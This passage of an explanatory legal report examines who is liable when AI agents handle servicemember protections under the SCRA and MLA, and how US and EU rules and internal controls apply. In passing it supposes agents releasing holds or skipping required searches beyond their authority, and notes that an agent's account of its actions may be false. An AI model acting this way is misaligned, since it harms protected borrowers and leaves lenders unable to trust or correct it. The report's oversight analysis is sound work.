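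The reservist can also sue for damages herself under section 4042, and if she wins, the court can make the lender pay her legal fees. The section lets servicemembers bring class actions even if their contracts forbid it. But in *Espin v. Citibank* (2025), a federal appeals court held that that right doesn't prevent a lender from enforcing an arbitration clause against an SCRA claim. The SCRA also excludes a borrower's time in service from lawsuit deadlines, so a lender can face a claim years after the repossession.

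An MLA violation voids the loan contract, so the lender can lose the whole loan. The borrower can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, and an arbitration clause can't stop her from suing. She must sue within two years of discovering the violation or five years of its occurrence, whichever comes first. The MLA also treats a company that buys the loan as a creditor, so a bank that buys a portfolio of personal loans may also be liable for the mistakes of the seller's agent, unless the safe harbor covers them.

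### When the other companies are liable

Of the other parties, servicers are the easiest to hold liable, because section 4041 applies to any person who violates the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act (SCRA). The Justice Department brought its cases against Navient and Village Capital over their work as loan servicers.

The repossession contractor can also be liable. The SCRA's criminal provision covers anyone who knowingly takes a car in violation of the Act. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act separately forbids a repossession company from taking property it has no present right to possess. If a neighbour tells the contractor that the borrower is deployed, the contractor should therefore stop and call the lender, even if the lender's AI agent has approved the order.

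The liability of the agent's vendor is less certain. The Consumer Financial Protection Act bans unfair, deceptive and abusive conduct by companies that provide a material service to a lender, although only government agencies can enforce that ban. A vendor whose agent talks to borrowers about their debts probably provides such a service. Under Regulation B, a vendor that regularly participates in credit decisions could also count as a creditor.

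A 2024 ruling on hiring software suggests another route. A federal court let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applicants, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. A borrower might similarly argue that a lender had delegated its SCRA checks to a vendor, but that argument is untested, and the SCRA is worded differently from employment law.

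The model developer is harder to hold liable. It has no contract with the borrower, and US courts often deny negligence claims for purely financial losses between strangers. A developer that sells the same model to all kinds of businesses may also fall within the Consumer Financial Protection Act's exception for general business support.

If a credit bureau supplied the wrong data, the borrower may have a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as Sergio Ramirez did. She is unlikely to recover damages from the DMDC, because it is part of the federal government, which generally can't be sued for damages for negligently giving out wrong information.

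### What contracts can shift

A contract between the lender and the vendor can require the vendor to reimburse the lender, but it can't reduce what the lender owes the reservist, because she isn't a party to it.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) advises banks to write the agent's authority into the contract, including exactly when it must stop and ask a person. For an SCRA agent, the contract could allow searches and holds but forbid releasing a hold or refusing the interest cap. If the agent released a hold, the lender would only have to show that the agent exceeded its authority, which is easier than proving that a language model was defective.

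Mayer Brown adds that the parties may limit the vendor's liability to material breaches while still requiring the vendor to report every action outside the agent's authority. The lender needs those reports because a skipped DMDC search on a civilian's account, though it causes no loss, may be the only warning before the agent skips a search on a reservist's account.

The contract should also require advance notice when the vendor changes the model, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) suggests. Simpson and colleagues found that a model's scores could change within a month without announcement, so the lender should also keep running its own tests.

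A vendor's promise to reimburse the lender may not cover much of the loss. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), claims without giving a source that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If a vendor with such a cap charges $150,000 a year and its agent causes $499,380 in losses, the minimum in CarMax's settlement including the penalty, the vendor would pay $150,000 and the lender would bear the other $349,380. Insurance may not help, because American Banker also reports that insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

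### The gap in bank supervision

US banks managed model risk under SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, until the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls generative and agentic AI models novel and rapidly evolving, and says "they are not within the scope of this guidance". But it adds that a bank's risk management "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for whatever the document leaves out.

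SR 26-2 also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank uses an agent to read military orders and ordinary code to compare the dates, the guidance covers neither step. It might cover a statistical score for possible sanctions matches.

Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 has limited force. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners won't criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance doesn't apply to nonbank lenders, which make many car loans.

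When the agencies issued the guidance, the OCC (2026) announced that they would publish a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk generally and banks' use of AI, including agents. The request doesn't appear to have come out by the end of November. The FDIC has published a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology. In it, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments.

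Meanwhile, Reuters reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that examiners from the three agencies were questioning banks about limits on agents, audit trails and ways to shut agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The questions focused on areas such as cybersecurity, not consumer lending.

### The rules that partly fill the gap

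The most detailed federal response is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on 4 November. ("Super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI, following an executive order.) The framework creates no enforceable requirements and covers only the banks the OCC supervises.

The framework bases controls on the consequences of a failure. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Its sample ranking has four tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest and agent-initiated customer messages in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). An action's tier depends on whether it is reversible, how it affects customers and how much autonomy the agent has. On those factors, an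 agent that can order a repossession belongs in the highest tier, even if its only task is to compare two dates.

Under the framework, examiners may also treat an action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. This would include skipping the military-status search on an account that turns out to be a civilian's.

State regulators' guidance covers more of the companies that make car loans. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework with examination questions, lists of documents to request and a worksheet for ranking uses of AI by risk. It includes supplements for nonbanks on vendors, model risk and consumer protection (National Law Review, *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to Pape's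 *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Each agency can decide how much of the framework to use.

Colorado has gone further by passing a law with binding duties. It applies when automated technology materially influences a decision that significantly affects whether a person can get services such as loans, or on what terms. The state adopted detailed rules on 19 November, and National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly cover servicing and collection. Companies will have to give notices, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, provide human review. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement while a lawsuit continues.

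Colorado's law probably covers an agent that denies a borrower the 6 percent cap, since the denial changes what the borrower pays. The law doesn't cover every legal status check. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists sanctions compliance and routine operational decisions among the statute's exclusions, and a lender might argue that a DMDC search before repossession is routine. That argument would be weak if the result determined whether the borrower kept her car. Under the October draft of the rules, a lender that buys its technology from a vendor still has the duties of the company making the decision.

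By July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against many nonbank lenders, had proposed a policy on financial firms' use of AI tools, according to a Ballard Spahr newsletter item headlined "FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy". FTC policy statements explain how the agency interprets existing law and don't create new offences.

Mortgage lenders also have duties under their contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many US home loans. Freddie Mac's requirements for governing AI took effect in March 2026, and Fannie Mae issued its own later that year. A lender that breaks these companies' rules can lose the right to sell them loans. The requirements don't apply to car loans or credit cards.

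| Rule | Whom it reaches | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Current guidance, but excludes agents |
| OCC framework | National banks and federal savings associations | In use by examiners; not enforceable |
| State supervisors' framework | State-regulated banks and nonbanks | Released; optional for each state |
| FTC policy on AI accuracy | Financial firms under the FTC's authority | Proposed by July |
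| Colorado's law and rules | Companies making covered decisions about people in Colorado | Rules adopted; law due to start on 1 January 2027; enforcement restricted |
| Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's requirements | Lenders and servicers that do business with them | Binding by contract |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Providers and users of listed AI systems in the EU | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

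### Whether the EU AI Act covers a status check

Under the EU AI Act, systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score are high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, test accuracy, document the systems and design them for human oversight. Lenders that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must keep the logs.

A sanctions check that reports only whether a customer matches a listed person does not evaluate creditworthiness, so it appears to fall outside this category, as would a check of military status. An insolvency check whose result feeds into a credit score is different because it is part of a system that evaluates creditworthiness.

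How a lender divides these checks among agents can therefore determine its duties. If one agent screens names, reads insolvency records and recommends whether the applicant can repay, its intended purpose includes evaluating creditworthiness, and the high-risk duties would probably apply to the whole agent. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, but not if they profile people.

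The Act can also shift the provider's duties from one company to another. A lender that adapts a general-purpose AI system to judge creditworthiness can become the provider of a high-risk system. It then can't leave the testing and documentation to the model's developer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a refused loan.

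### Is existing liability enough?

Some experts believe regulators can supervise agents with existing laws and methods. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools they can use now. The OCC's framework similarly places AI risks within existing categories such as compliance and credit risk.

Strict liability for repossession supports this view because it gives the lender a reason to control any technology that could lead it to take a protected borrower's car. A rule written for today's agents could soon be outdated, and a lender could avoid it by calling its product ordinary automation.

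*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts state attorneys general, who want Congress to act on AI in finance, with the federal agencies, which decided to leave agents out of their guidance. The opinion article in American Banker supports removing rules that don't fit language models, but only if they are replaced. According to Ballard Spahr's summary of his views, the law professor David Hoffman observes that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time. It is unclear whether that will be enough for agents.

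Liability works less well when the borrower's loss is small or hard to notice. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 requests for the interest cap, each worth $331, Goldman and Katz's estimate for an average auto loan. If only one borrower in 20 complains and gets the money back, the lender would repay $16,550 and keep $314,450 that it should have forgiven. A class action or a Justice Department case could recover the rest, but only if someone discovers the pattern. Arbitration clauses also make class actions harder.

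The MLA safe harbor leaves another gap, because a lender that follows the prescribed check owes the borrower nothing if the result is wrong.

Both gaps also exist when people do the work, so they support better general rules more than rules about agents. A general rule could require lenders to search for eligible borrowers every month, as federal student loan servicers already do. The case for agent-specific rules is strongest where the technology creates a new problem. A vendor can change a model without telling the lender, an agent can treat identical borrowers differently, and its account of what it did may be false. Rules requiring notice of model changes, repeated testing and independent logs would address these problems without replacing the lender's existing liability.

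### Named duties inside the lender

The American Banker article asks bankers whether they could name, without making a phone call, the person accountable for each agent. For legal status checks, one accountable person isn't enough, because the person who runs the agent shouldn't also approve its rules and judge its mistakes.

The rule needs an owner who understands the law, such as a senior compliance lawyer. She decides when protection starts, what evidence is sufficient and when the answer is "cannot determine". She also keeps the test cases and watches for changes in the law. The head of collections is a poor choice, because a looser rule would make that department's results look better. The owner needs a deputy who can act if Congress extends a protection while she is away.

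Another person should approve changes to the agent, including a new model version, new instructions, a new data source or a cheaper reasoning setting, since each can alter its answers. SR 26-2 doesn't cover agents, but its idea of "effective challenge" fits this job. The reviewer should have expertise, independence and enough standing to get something changed. She should also have a deadline, because a late approval can leave an outdated policy in use, as it did in Guda and colleagues' system.

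Several people should be able to stop the agent, including complaints staff and the engineer on call. According to National Law Review, the OCC framework calls for a human overseer with the information, authority and capacity to halt a system. Staff who learn that a servicemember's car is being repossessed shouldn't need a committee's permission to stop the agent. Restarting it should require sign-off from both the rule's owner and the person who approves changes.

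The lender also has to decide what happens when it stops an agent. If it switches off the agent that checks military status but lets repossession orders continue, contractors could take cars from servicemembers whom the check would have protected. A stop should block new repossessions, recall orders that contractors already hold, and leave existing holds and interest caps in place. Ordinary software should keep running the scheduled DMDC searches. The lender can test this with a practice shutdown, checking whether contractors receive the recall before they take a car.

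One person needs the authority and budget to find and repay the people already harmed by an agent's errors. According to Legal 500, the OCC framework suggests that banks identify everyone affected by an error, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the work is complete.

Suppose the lender discovers that its code started protection on the day reservists reported for duty instead of the day they received their orders. The person in charge would search for every repossession between those dates, including those that drew no complaint. She would return the cars where possible, pay for losses and correct the credit reports. The same fault would have shortened the period covered by the interest cap, so she would also recalculate interest, including for borrowers who never missed a payment. The lender should pay borrowers before it settles any dispute with the vendor.

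MLA errors require a different search, because the lender is not allowed to query the Defense Department's database about old loans. It would have to search its own files for evidence such as military pay stubs, orders and complaints. If it has sold some of the loans or moved them to another servicer, the contracts should already specify which company searches those files and which pays the borrowers.
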